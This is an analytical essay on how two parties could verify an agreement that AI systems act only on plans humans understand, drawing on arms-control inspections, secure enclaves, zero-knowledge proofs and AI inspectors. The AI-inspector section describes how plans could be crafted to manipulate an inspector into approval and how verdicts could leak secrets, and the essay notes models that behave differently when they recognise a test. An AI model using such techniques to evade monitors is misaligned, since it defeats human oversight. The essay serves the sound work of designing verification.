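Managed access comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member state can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The inspected state may protect secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to enter only a set number of buildings, which they choose. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way. No state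 appears to have ever demanded a challenge inspection, so the evidence on how well these rules work comes mostly from practice exercises.

A could hide parts of a plan in the same way. In the ice cream order, it could black out the supplier and shop names, and an inspector could still see why the forecast, past sales and freezers justified ordering 30% more. But in a redesign of A's training methods, the secret is the reason the methods work. If A blacks that out, the inspector can't judge whether the reviewers understood the plan. A chemist can test a sample for nerve agent without learning the factory's recipe, but there is no similar test for whether reviewers understood a plan.

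Letting inspectors choose plans at random works better, provided that A can't remove any from the sample. The earlier sample of 300 plans out of 2,000 would include about three of the 20 that reviewers had not understood. If A may withhold 5% of the sample as too sensitive, that is 15 plans, enough to hide all three. A plan that A won't show under managed access should therefore stay in the sample and go to a more protective kind of inspection.

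### Inspectors who keep the secret

In that stricter inspection, people cleared by both sides could read the whole plan and question the reviewer. Harack and colleagues suggest that these inspectors work in a neutral building that A and B both monitor, and send out only a yes-or-no answer for each judgment. Microsoft and Huawei set precedents for such controlled access by letting governments examine their source code in secure rooms.

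Human assessors' memories can't be wiped like a computer's. Harack and colleagues consider banning assessors from working for any state or leading AI company for some years afterwards. In extreme cases, they also consider having assessors live and work in isolation for years, though they think this would be unworkable in most situations. Even the employment ban would shrink the already small pool of qualified people, since few would give up their next job at an AI company to assess A's reviewers.

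Delaying the inspection would reduce the risk from what inspectors remember. Scher and Thiergart note that if AI develops quickly, the secrets an inspector has seen may be obsolete within months or a couple of years. The reviewer would still have to take her test within days, but she could answer a standard set of questions in a sealed room. A could deposit a hash of her answers with the neutral body, and the inspectors could read the plan and the answers six months later. They would lose the chance to ask follow-up questions, and B would learn of a breach only after the plan had taken effect.

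Human inspectors still offer the best evidence that reviewers understand a plan, because they can listen to a reviewer explain it. But B has to trust the inspectors' honesty and competence, since it can't read the plan to check their verdict.

### Computers that release only the result

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that hides its data and programs even from the computer's owner. It also issues a certificate that, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), can assure a user that a particular program produced the output from a particular input, without tampering.

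*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. Anthropic supplied an AI model, and the UK AI Safety Institute supplied biology questions and the code to test the model on them. Anthropic could not see the questions, and the institute could not see the model's weights. The test ran in a secure enclave, which certified that it had run only code that both had approved. Once the model and questions were in place, the test took under two hours.

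A and B could run the prediction test in the same way. A would load the plan and the simulation behind it, the approved program would put the questions to the reviewer and mark her answers, and B would receive only her score, such as 10 out of 12. Most inputs to a large plan probably make little difference, so the program would need to choose equal numbers of changes that raise the result, lower it and barely affect it. Otherwise a reviewer could pass by always answering "hardly moves". Somebody would also have to watch her to make sure nobody was helping, which they could do without seeing the screen.

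The certificate would show that the agreed test took place, but not that the test was good. Harack and colleagues stress that this approach works only for rules that can be turned into operations on digital data. An ordinary program can compare 12 predictions with 12 results, but it can't check whether a reviewer's explanation of the battery plan makes sense.

It is also unclear whether A's secrets would be safe. Scher and Thiergart were unsure in 2024 whether existing AI chips would hold out against a determined state. Harack and colleagues warn that someone with physical access to the hardware might extract data or change how it behaves, so they recommend putting the machines in a neutral data centre, where nothing goes in or out unless both sides agree. Two companies may already find the risk acceptable, at least for plans that a rival would not spend millions to steal.

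### Proofs that reveal nothing else

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model. They suit statements that a computer can check by itself, but "a qualified person understood this plan" depends on somebody's judgment. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that no method can give zero-knowledge proofs for every statement that depends on an outside judgment or measurement, even if the verifier has plenty of time.

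To illustrate their argument, suppose a drug company claims to know a molecule that passes 40 laboratory tests. There are 2⁴⁰ candidates, about a trillion, and each has a one in 2⁴⁰ chance of passing them all, so there is about a 37% chance that none does. A cheating company picks a molecule at random, pretends it passed every test, and otherwise follows the honest procedure. A prospective partner can also send molecules to the laboratory, but the cheat's messages will look the same as an honest company's unless the partner tests that molecule. Any procedure that catches cheats must therefore lead the partner to the molecule, so it would also reveal an honest company's secret.

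In the same way, B can't check a judgment about A's plan by having its own judge assess the plan, because B would have to see the plan. The proof assumes test results are random and rules out only a method that works in every case. People's judgments follow patterns, so a method that works for plans may still exist.

Chiesa and colleagues also offer a way around the problem. The judge signs each answer digitally, using a code that only the judge can produce and anyone can check. The company can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds genuine answers supporting its claim. In A's case, an examiner would question the reviewer and sign the word "passed" together with the hash of the plan. A could later prove to B that at least 290 of the 300 plans drawn for examination had signed passes, without revealing which ones.

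The examiner would still see the plan, and B would still have to trust the examiner to sign only honest verdicts and keep the signing key safe. The proof would only remove B's need to trust whoever collects and adds up the verdicts. That is useful if A adds them up, but of little use if a neutral body does.

### An AI inspector

An AI model, whose memory can be wiped, could replace the human inspector. It would read the plan, the simulation files and the decision record inside a sealed computer, and report a single finding. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025) argues that a capable model can act as a trusted third party between people who don't trust each other. The model must keep nothing from one case to the next, information must move only along paths fixed in advance, and the system can restrict the model to a few approved outputs. *Trusted Model Environment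 for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports a prototype that runs such models in secure hardware, with a separate module that checks the output and rewrites anything that would reveal sensitive inputs.

If the inspector reports that the battery plan is understandable, that shows only that a machine could follow it. The manager who approved the plan may still not understand why it connects the milk price to the batteries.

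This error would grow as AI improves. Suppose A's reviewers fail to understand 100 of the 2,000 plans in a week, and the inspector can follow 80 of those, so it reports 20 as opaque. A year later, a better inspector can follow 95 and reports only five. B would think A had become four times as careful, although the reviewers still failed to understand 100 plans a week.

A negative finding is more useful. If a capable model with access to every file can't explain a plan, either the reviewers know something that is missing from the record or nobody understands the plan. Either is a good reason to send a human examiner.

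The AI inspector would be more useful if it tested the reviewer's understanding instead of examining the plan. It could ask her to explain the plan in her own words, question her closely on the weak points and mark her answers. B would then need to know whether the inspector marks as a competent person would. The jury of AI models that judged security analyses did not, so A and B should check any inspector before relying on it. They could have the inspector and a human panel examine the same reviewers on 200 old plans that are no longer secret, and compare the marks.

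Both sides must also trust the inspector. If B builds it, A will worry that it could leak secrets. Even yes-or-no answers can carry a message, since 300 verdicts are 300 bits, enough for about 37 characters of text. Giving B only the number of failures, from 0 to 300, reduces this to about eight bits. If A builds the inspector, B will worry that it passes everything. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two sides build it together, so that both can trust that it is competent and contains no hidden instructions to leak secrets.

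Even a jointly built inspector could be fooled, because A's system writes the plans and could include a passage designed to make the inspector approve a plan. Scher and Thiergart say models would need to become more resistant to such manipulation. Planting opaque plans would test whether the inspector catches them, but it wouldn't reveal a hidden rule to pass any plan that contains a certain phrase, because B wouldn't know which phrase to include. A and B could each supply an inspector and send any plan on which the two disagreed to a human examiner, so a hidden rule would have to be in both inspectors to work.

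A one-word finding is also a poor basis for an accusation. If the inspector fails a reviewer without giving reasons, A can't answer the charge and the neutral body can't judge it, but giving reasons may reveal the plan. Harack and colleagues propose bringing in human assessors when automated checks find a problem. That seems right here, since B would otherwise be using verdicts nobody could explain to enforce a rule against opaque plans.

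### Three inspections or seven

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a War on the Rocks article, looks at how the United States and the Soviet Union handled this tradeoff in early 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. Each visit would give some assurance but also a chance to spy. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. The two sides had other disagreements as well, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

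Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. Suppose there had been 50 suspicious tremors in a year, one of them a secret test, and the inspectors had picked sites at random. Three visits would have had a 6% chance of finding the test, and seven would have had a 14% chance. Seismologists could help estimate those chances, but their expertise couldn't determine which was good enough.

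He argues that the same problem can reinforce itself in AI agreements. A party that fears spying restricts what it shows. This leaves the other side with more doubt, which its domestic critics use to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard takes more intrusive inspection, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis doesn't necessarily help, because AI tools that catch more violations can also infer more from harmless data, including data that the other side stored years earlier.

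Daley's example is an agreement to declare large training runs, but the cycle could easily start between A and B. Suppose B learns each year how many of 300 examinations A's reviewers failed, and then asks for a breakdown by subject. This would help B see which kinds of plans A's reviewers missed, but it might also reveal that A had begun proposing many changes to its training methods, and therefore that a new model was on the way. If A refuses, B will wonder what A is hiding.

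However, B can gain assurance while learning almost nothing more about A's plans. If the neutral body doubled its examinations from 300 to 600, B would still receive a single number, but A's secrets would be more exposed to the neutral body, which would need about 14 full-time examiners instead of seven. If each examiner had a 1% chance of passing on a secret in a year, the chance of at least one leak would rise from about 7% to 13%. A would be right to count that as a drawback.

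Daley wants inspections to be "filterable", meaning that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else and the inspected party can check what inspectors collected, kept and disclosed. Even for computing, he only conjectures that this would work against a state. Plans are harder to inspect this way because the part that shows whether a reviewer understood is often the secret itself. So A and B should expect some leakage and agree in advance how much they will accept for a given level of assurance.

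A and B could work out those figures before A shows anybody a real secret. Daley's precedent is a group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing. A and B could spend a few months trying each method on invented plans and on old ones that are no longer valuable. If the trials showed that examiners miss three in ten opaque plans, both sides would know that when they signed, and neither could later claim it as a new discovery and demand more access.

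## Looking for concealed use of opaque plans

Even if A and B protect each other's secrets well, their examiners can read only the plans that A has recorded. Suppose the supermarket's head of pricing asks the chain's AI model how to raise profits in the north, and it recommends the battery plan. She can't see why it should work, but the model's last suggestion did well, so she emails the depots and the pricing team herself to carry it out, without having the plan reviewed or logged.

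### Why such a breach leaves little trace

The rule allowed everything she did until she sent the emails. She was an authorised user of a declared model on declared chips, and staff ask it for ideas all day. To an outsider, the breach looks like a manager raising the price of milk. To prove it, B would need a copy of Sunday's session, a link between that session and the emails, and evidence that she didn't understand the plan. But A may not have kept a copy, the emails are in her own words, and by the time B asks, she may have thought of reasons for the plan that she didn't have when she acted on it.

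Secretly training a large model leaves B much more evidence to find than secretly using an opaque plan. Training occupies thousands of chips for months, in a building that draws electricity and gives off heat, and it needs a team to run it. A plan can be produced in a single session and taken out of the building as a page of text.

Research is also hard to count, so the closest existing work deals with limits on AI research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) asks how governments could check that nobody is doing research that an agreement has banned. According to an analysis Scher cites, developing about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100s provide. (The H100 is an NVIDIA chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.) Scher considers clusters of that size "effectively undetectable".

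For now, inspectors could watch the researchers instead. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to advanced AI development, few enough to monitor. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a hidden project will need only chips. Hidden use of opaque plans already needs only chips, because the AI system does the planning that nobody on the staff could do.

### Twenty-eight ways to look for forbidden research

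Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups. Five of them, such as training researchers in the rules, are not verification in the usual sense but would still give a rival some reassurance.

| Group | Number | Examples | What it could reveal about an unlogged plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence, search warrants, sting operations | A hidden team or site |
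| Watching declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, code review by AI, registering research in advance | Staff who act without a record |
| Checking declared chips | 5 | Classifying what the chips do, reviewing training runs for new methods | A large training run with no approved plan behind it |
| Keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading | 3 | Limits on models that can do AI research | Very little, since A may use the model that wrote the plan |

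Scher thinks that whistleblowers and intelligence would probably be best at detecting covert projects, and that automated checks would work best inside declared organisations. These checks help less with a comprehension rule. An AI reviewer can judge from a piece of code whether it contains a new training algorithm, but it can't tell from the battery plan whether the head of pricing understood the plan.

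It could still look for plans that have no record. Scher suggests running classifiers over everything users ask a model and everything it answers. At A, a classifier could flag each answer that proposes a consequential action, and the auditors would check whether a matching plan had gone to the reviewers. Many flagged answers would be innocent, since staff ask for ideas and then drop them. If A's staff hold 100,000 sessions a week and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, the auditors have about 1,000 sessions to look into. Users could also disguise what they are asking for. Scher expects that AI companies could easily add a new subject to the classifiers they already run, but would struggle to prove to outsiders that the classifiers cover every chip.

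The most useful idea for B is to review large training runs for new methods. Somebody might develop a method on a small hidden cluster, but using it on a leading model would take a large data centre, which the inspectors would probably know about. B could also use these reviews to find opaque plans. If A's biggest training run uses a method that isn't in any approved plan, A has to explain where it came from. This check wouldn't help with the milk price, but it covers AI development, where an opaque plan could do the most lasting harm.

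Some of the other mechanisms are cheap. For example, five or more employees from different divisions could sign a statement every quarter that no AI system's plan has bypassed the reviewers, as American chief executives must personally certify their companies' accounts. Scher warns that this would not work against a highly competent cheat, but it would still oblige the head of pricing's boss to ask her whether any plans had bypassed review.

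### Matching computing use to declared work

Harack and colleagues point out that computing power is finite, so the more of it A accounts for, the less is left for undeclared uses. This works well for training runs, because enough unaccounted-for computing power to train a leading model would be easy to notice.

Accounting for chip time can limit concealed planning only if the unexplained gap is tiny. Suppose A owns chips equal to 10,000 H100s and can account for 99% of their working time. The missing 1% equals 100 chips running all week, or 16,800 chip-hours. If a session that produces one consequential plan takes eight chips for an hour, the gap has room for 2,100 plans, more than the 2,000 that A declares. To limit the gap to 20 plans a week, B would need A's accounts to be accurate to about 0.01%. Power meters aren't that accurate, and crashed jobs or idle chips would cause larger errors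 even if A were honest. The eight chip-hours are only an illustration, and a real session might use less, since one set of chips can serve many users at once.

A could also have undeclared chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how small a data centre must be for searchers to miss it. Above about 10,000 H100s, a site draws some 10 megawatts and needs a row of cooling towers, which is unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. One satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s uses the kind of chillers found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits into a shipping container and uses ordinary air conditioning.

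Electricity records have the same weakness. A constant 10-megawatt load could also be a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine, and a 0.1-megawatt load resembles those of millions of ordinary businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers can still find most undisguised sites of 10,000 H100s or more, but they can't rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner is actively hiding it. Their threshold rests on a single public study, and they note that intelligence agencies may do better.

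They also estimate that on the order of a million AI chips are unaccounted for, out of about 20 million. Most of the unaccounted-for chips probably belong to ordinary companies that nobody has traced. But a million chips would make 125,000 clusters of eight, and B would have to worry about even a single cluster.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that bans clusters of more than 16 H100s outside monitored buildings. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. That is a strict limit for an agreement about training, but a cluster of eight would still be legal. A rule that AI systems act only on plans humans understand would need a limit low enough to cover office equipment, and no inspectorate could enforce that. B would do better to put the same effort into tracing A's actions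 back to their records, because prices and training runs are harder to hide than a session with an AI system.

### Challenge inspections and intelligence

If B suspects a particular site, it can ask to inspect it, as states can under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on challenge inspections. The challenged state has no right to refuse, and the treaty's executive council can block an abusive request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. No state has used this right, perhaps because a state that accuses another and finds nothing looks foolish and can expect a challenge in return.

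Scher suggests search warrants for property, files and computers, approved by an international judge whom the host country has accepted. A search might turn up researchers' notes, because experiments are hard to keep in one's head, but the head of pricing had no need to write anything down. Inspectors who came within days might find a record of Sunday's session on the model's server or her laptop, but after a year they would probably find only the emails.

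They would also have to know where to look. Suppose A has 200 offices, depots and rented rooms, one of which holds the evidence, and B may make four challenge visits a year. If B picks at random, it has a 2% chance of visiting the right one. If a tip narrows the choice to five places, the chance rises to 80%.

A tip could come from a whistleblower or from intelligence. Scher's list includes intercepted messages, financial records that show who is renting chips or hiring, and informants close to the researchers. A rival company can't lawfully use most of these sources, but it can read A's job advertisements, company filings and research papers, and ask its suppliers what they have heard. A state has satellites and spies. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START protected some of that work by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's monitoring. START, signed in 1991,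 also required both sides to broadcast the data from their missile tests unencrypted. A and B could copy this by publishing when each large training run starts, so that neither depends on the other's reports.

Intelligence agencies are good at finding sites, money and people, but they will rarely learn what a manager understood when she sent an email. Harack and colleagues don't expect spying or hacking to give a state reliable, continuing access to the details of a rival's computations. Intelligence is more useful for checking whether A has left something out of its declarations.

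The neutral body could also run sting operations, in which a stranger offers one of A's managers a profitable plan with no explanation, to see whether the manager sends it to the reviewers. Staff would resent this, and one manager's failure wouldn't show that others are cheating. Scher also warns that governments could misuse such mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A and B should therefore agree on a limit, such as ten offers a year, and let the neutral body alone decide who receives them.

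### Weapons and other things that move

Searching is hardest if A and B are states and the plans are military. Harack and colleagues are less hopeful about verifying AI-enabled weapons than data centres, and expect that even five years of serious effort would allow only limited verification of weapons.

An inspector might examine a drone in its hangar and confirm which AI model it carries, but the owner could change the software the next day. She could instead confirm that the onboard AI has no way to fire the weapon, or that the drone's computer is too weak for full autonomy. But another AI system could send the order to fire by radio from a base. The inspection would also reveal how the drone works, and almost any detail could help an enemy defeat it.

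For military computing, Harack and colleagues suggest small data centres in shipping containers. Both sides would inspect the hardware and seal the container, and the owner would then move it to a secret location. The container would keep sending evidence of what its chips were doing, and if the signal stopped, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection. They call the idea highly speculative, partly because the signal itself could give away the location. Even if the container worked perfectly, the evidence would cover only the computing, and an officer who received a plan from it might still have followed it without understanding it.

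A more realistic agreement would exempt a fixed number of military systems and make each side declare how many exemptions it was using. Harack and colleagues propose such exemptions as a way to get an agreement started. B would learn something from the count, but the exempted systems might include the ones whose plans matter most, such as those that advise on moving nuclear submarines.

Laptops and phones pose a civilian version of the problem. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis. A model small enough to run on a laptop is probably not yet good enough for A to want its advice on redesigning training methods, but it may be good enough for questions about milk prices, and small models keep improving.

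### Results too good for the declared process

B can also check whether A is doing better than its approved plans can explain. Scher proposes testing AI models for unexplained gains in ability, because if models improve despite an agreement that restricts research and computing, somebody may be breaking it. But researchers can't predict well how much a change in training will improve a model, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Scher concludes that such results are useful only for deciding where to investigate.

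A simple calculation supports that caution. Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A is cheating, and A then releases a model far better than its approved methods would suggest. Among 1,000 companies like A, 100 would be cheating and 900 would be honest. If half of the cheats release such a model in a given year, and a tenth of the honest companies do so through luck or good work, then 50 of the 140 surprises come from cheats. B should now put the chance that A is cheating at about 36%, which is high enough to justify asking for records, although A is still more likely to be honest than not.

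A party can also supply an innocent explanation for its success. In the Second World War the British read many of the enemy's coded messages and used them to find supply ships in the Mediterranean. Before attacking a convoy, they often sent an aircraft to be seen near it, so that the enemy would think the aircraft had found it. German investigators looked into the navy's losses more than once and decided that its codes were safe.

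So B should ask A for the approved plan behind the surprise, and the neutral body should test whether that plan is enough to produce it. If A says that a new way of ordering its training data made the difference, the neutral body could train two small models, one with the new order and one without. A clear gain would support A's account. Some methods work only at full size, so finding no gain would be weaker evidence against it.

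This test can't detect cheating that doesn't improve A's results overall. If A's managers followed 50 opaque plans and the gains and losses cancelled out, A's results would look ordinary.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union was one of the three states that kept the treaty's official documents, along with the United States and Britain. According to Harack and colleagues, the treaty lacked inspections partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Inspectors would also have had to examine civilian laboratories and might have learned their trade secrets.

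The Soviet government kept and expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical business. The same sort of tank can grow germs for vaccines or for weapons, so a visitor could have seen the equipment without learning its purpose.

In 1979 more than 60 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed infected meat, and the United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention allowed a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Some Western scientists found the meat explanation plausible for years. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military had been responsible, and a study published in 1994 showed that most of the victims had lived or worked downwind of the laboratory.

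Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, exposed the scale of the programme after defecting to Britain in October 1989. American and British officials then pressed the Soviet government in private, and a joint team visited four sites in January 1991, where staff denied any work on weapons. Kanatjan Alibekov, one of the officials who had organised the visits, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in detail.

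Tens of thousands of people had worked for Biopreparat, but none of them gave a foreign government a full account for 14 years. This fits the earlier calculation in which fear silences everybody at once. The visits revealed much less than the defectors did. Inspectors would have had a better chance with the right to return, take samples and interview staff in private, though Iraq's scientists showed that private interviews may yield little.

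Using an opaque plan requires neither tanks nor a workforce. If the head of pricing tells nobody where her idea came from, no colleague can expose her. Defectors are more likely to expose a breach that A's management has organised. The agreement should also send B's complaints to a body that A can't block, which would avoid the treaty's other weakness.

### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose B again starts with a 10% suspicion of A, and that an audit catches a cheat 30% of the time and wrongly flags an honest company 5% of the time. Of 1,000 companies like A, 100 cheat, and 70 of those pass. Of the 900 honest ones, 855 pass. So 70 of the 925 companies that pass are cheats, and one clean audit lowers B's suspicion from 10% to about 7.6%.

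If A passes five audits that are independent of one another, B's suspicion falls to about 2.4%. If all five have the same blind spot, the other four add almost nothing to the first:

| Result | B's suspicion |
|---|---|
| No audit | 10% |
| One clean audit | 7.6% |
| Five clean audits, fully independent | 2.4% |
| Five clean audits, half of all cheats invisible to every one | 6.8% |
| Five clean audits with the same blind spot | about 7.6% |

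The fourth row assumes that half of all cheats hide their plans in places that no audit covers, and that each audit catches 60% of the rest, so each audit alone still catches 30% of cheats.

Audits that look quite different can share a blind spot. If B re-runs A's model, samples its decision records and examines its reviewers, all three checks start from the plans that A logged, so none would catch what the head of pricing did on Sunday. B could also use checks that don't start from those plans, such as tracing payments and prices back to their records or interviewing the people who pay for computing. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a cheat has a 20% chance of beating one check and a 5% chance of beating another, and because the checks are independent, a 1% chance of beating both. B should therefore spend its next hour on a check that starts from different evidence, even if that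 check is weaker than the ones it already has.

Improving an audit also works better than repeating a weak one. A single clean result from an audit that caught 80% of cheats, with the same rate of false accusations, would lower B's suspicion to 2.3%. Repeating the weak audit five times would give an honest company a 23% chance of at least one false accusation.

A failed audit doesn't prove cheating either. Of the 1,000 companies, 30 cheats and 45 honest companies would fail, so a company that fails has only a 40% chance of being a cheat. If A fails, B should investigate further, and the agreement should require A to allow it.

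These results depend on B's initial estimate of 10%, which B has no way to verify. If A's surprising model had already raised that estimate to 36%, one clean audit would lower it only to about 29%. Two honest people at B could read the same audits and disagree about whether to trust A, but they could at least agree on how strong the evidence from each audit is.

### How much doubt the parties can accept

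Harack and colleagues observe that no agreement has ever been perfectly verifiable. Parties have accepted very different amounts of doubt. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave both sides fairly high certainty, after years of negotiation and by concentrating on one kind of weapon. The countries negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention held out for decades until they had solved verification, while the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention accepted a ban without verification. A and B can calculate how much doubt remains, but they still have to decide how much to accept, as the United States and the Soviet Union found when they argued over whether to have three inspections or seven.

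Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. Verification can meet this standard even if it misses small violations. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and aims to discover within about a month if a state has diverted that much in a form ready for use.

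A and B could set their threshold by ranking subjects. They can't just count plans, because one opaque change to how A trains its best model could matter more than 1,000 opaque milk prices. For shop prices, they might accept that most breaches will go undetected. For changes to training, B might insist on an 80% chance of finding an unapproved method before A releases the model. The neutral body could estimate whether it meets that figure by planting unrecorded methods in practice runs and counting how many the auditors find.

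What a party can accept also depends on how it could respond if the other side cheated. President Nixon is said to have remarked that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons, so an undetected germ programme worried him less. B has no comparable response. It could leave the agreement and let its own systems act at once, but if A has spent a year building on methods that B has never seen, B may not catch up. For changes to training, when B learns of a breach therefore matters almost as much as whether it finds out at all.
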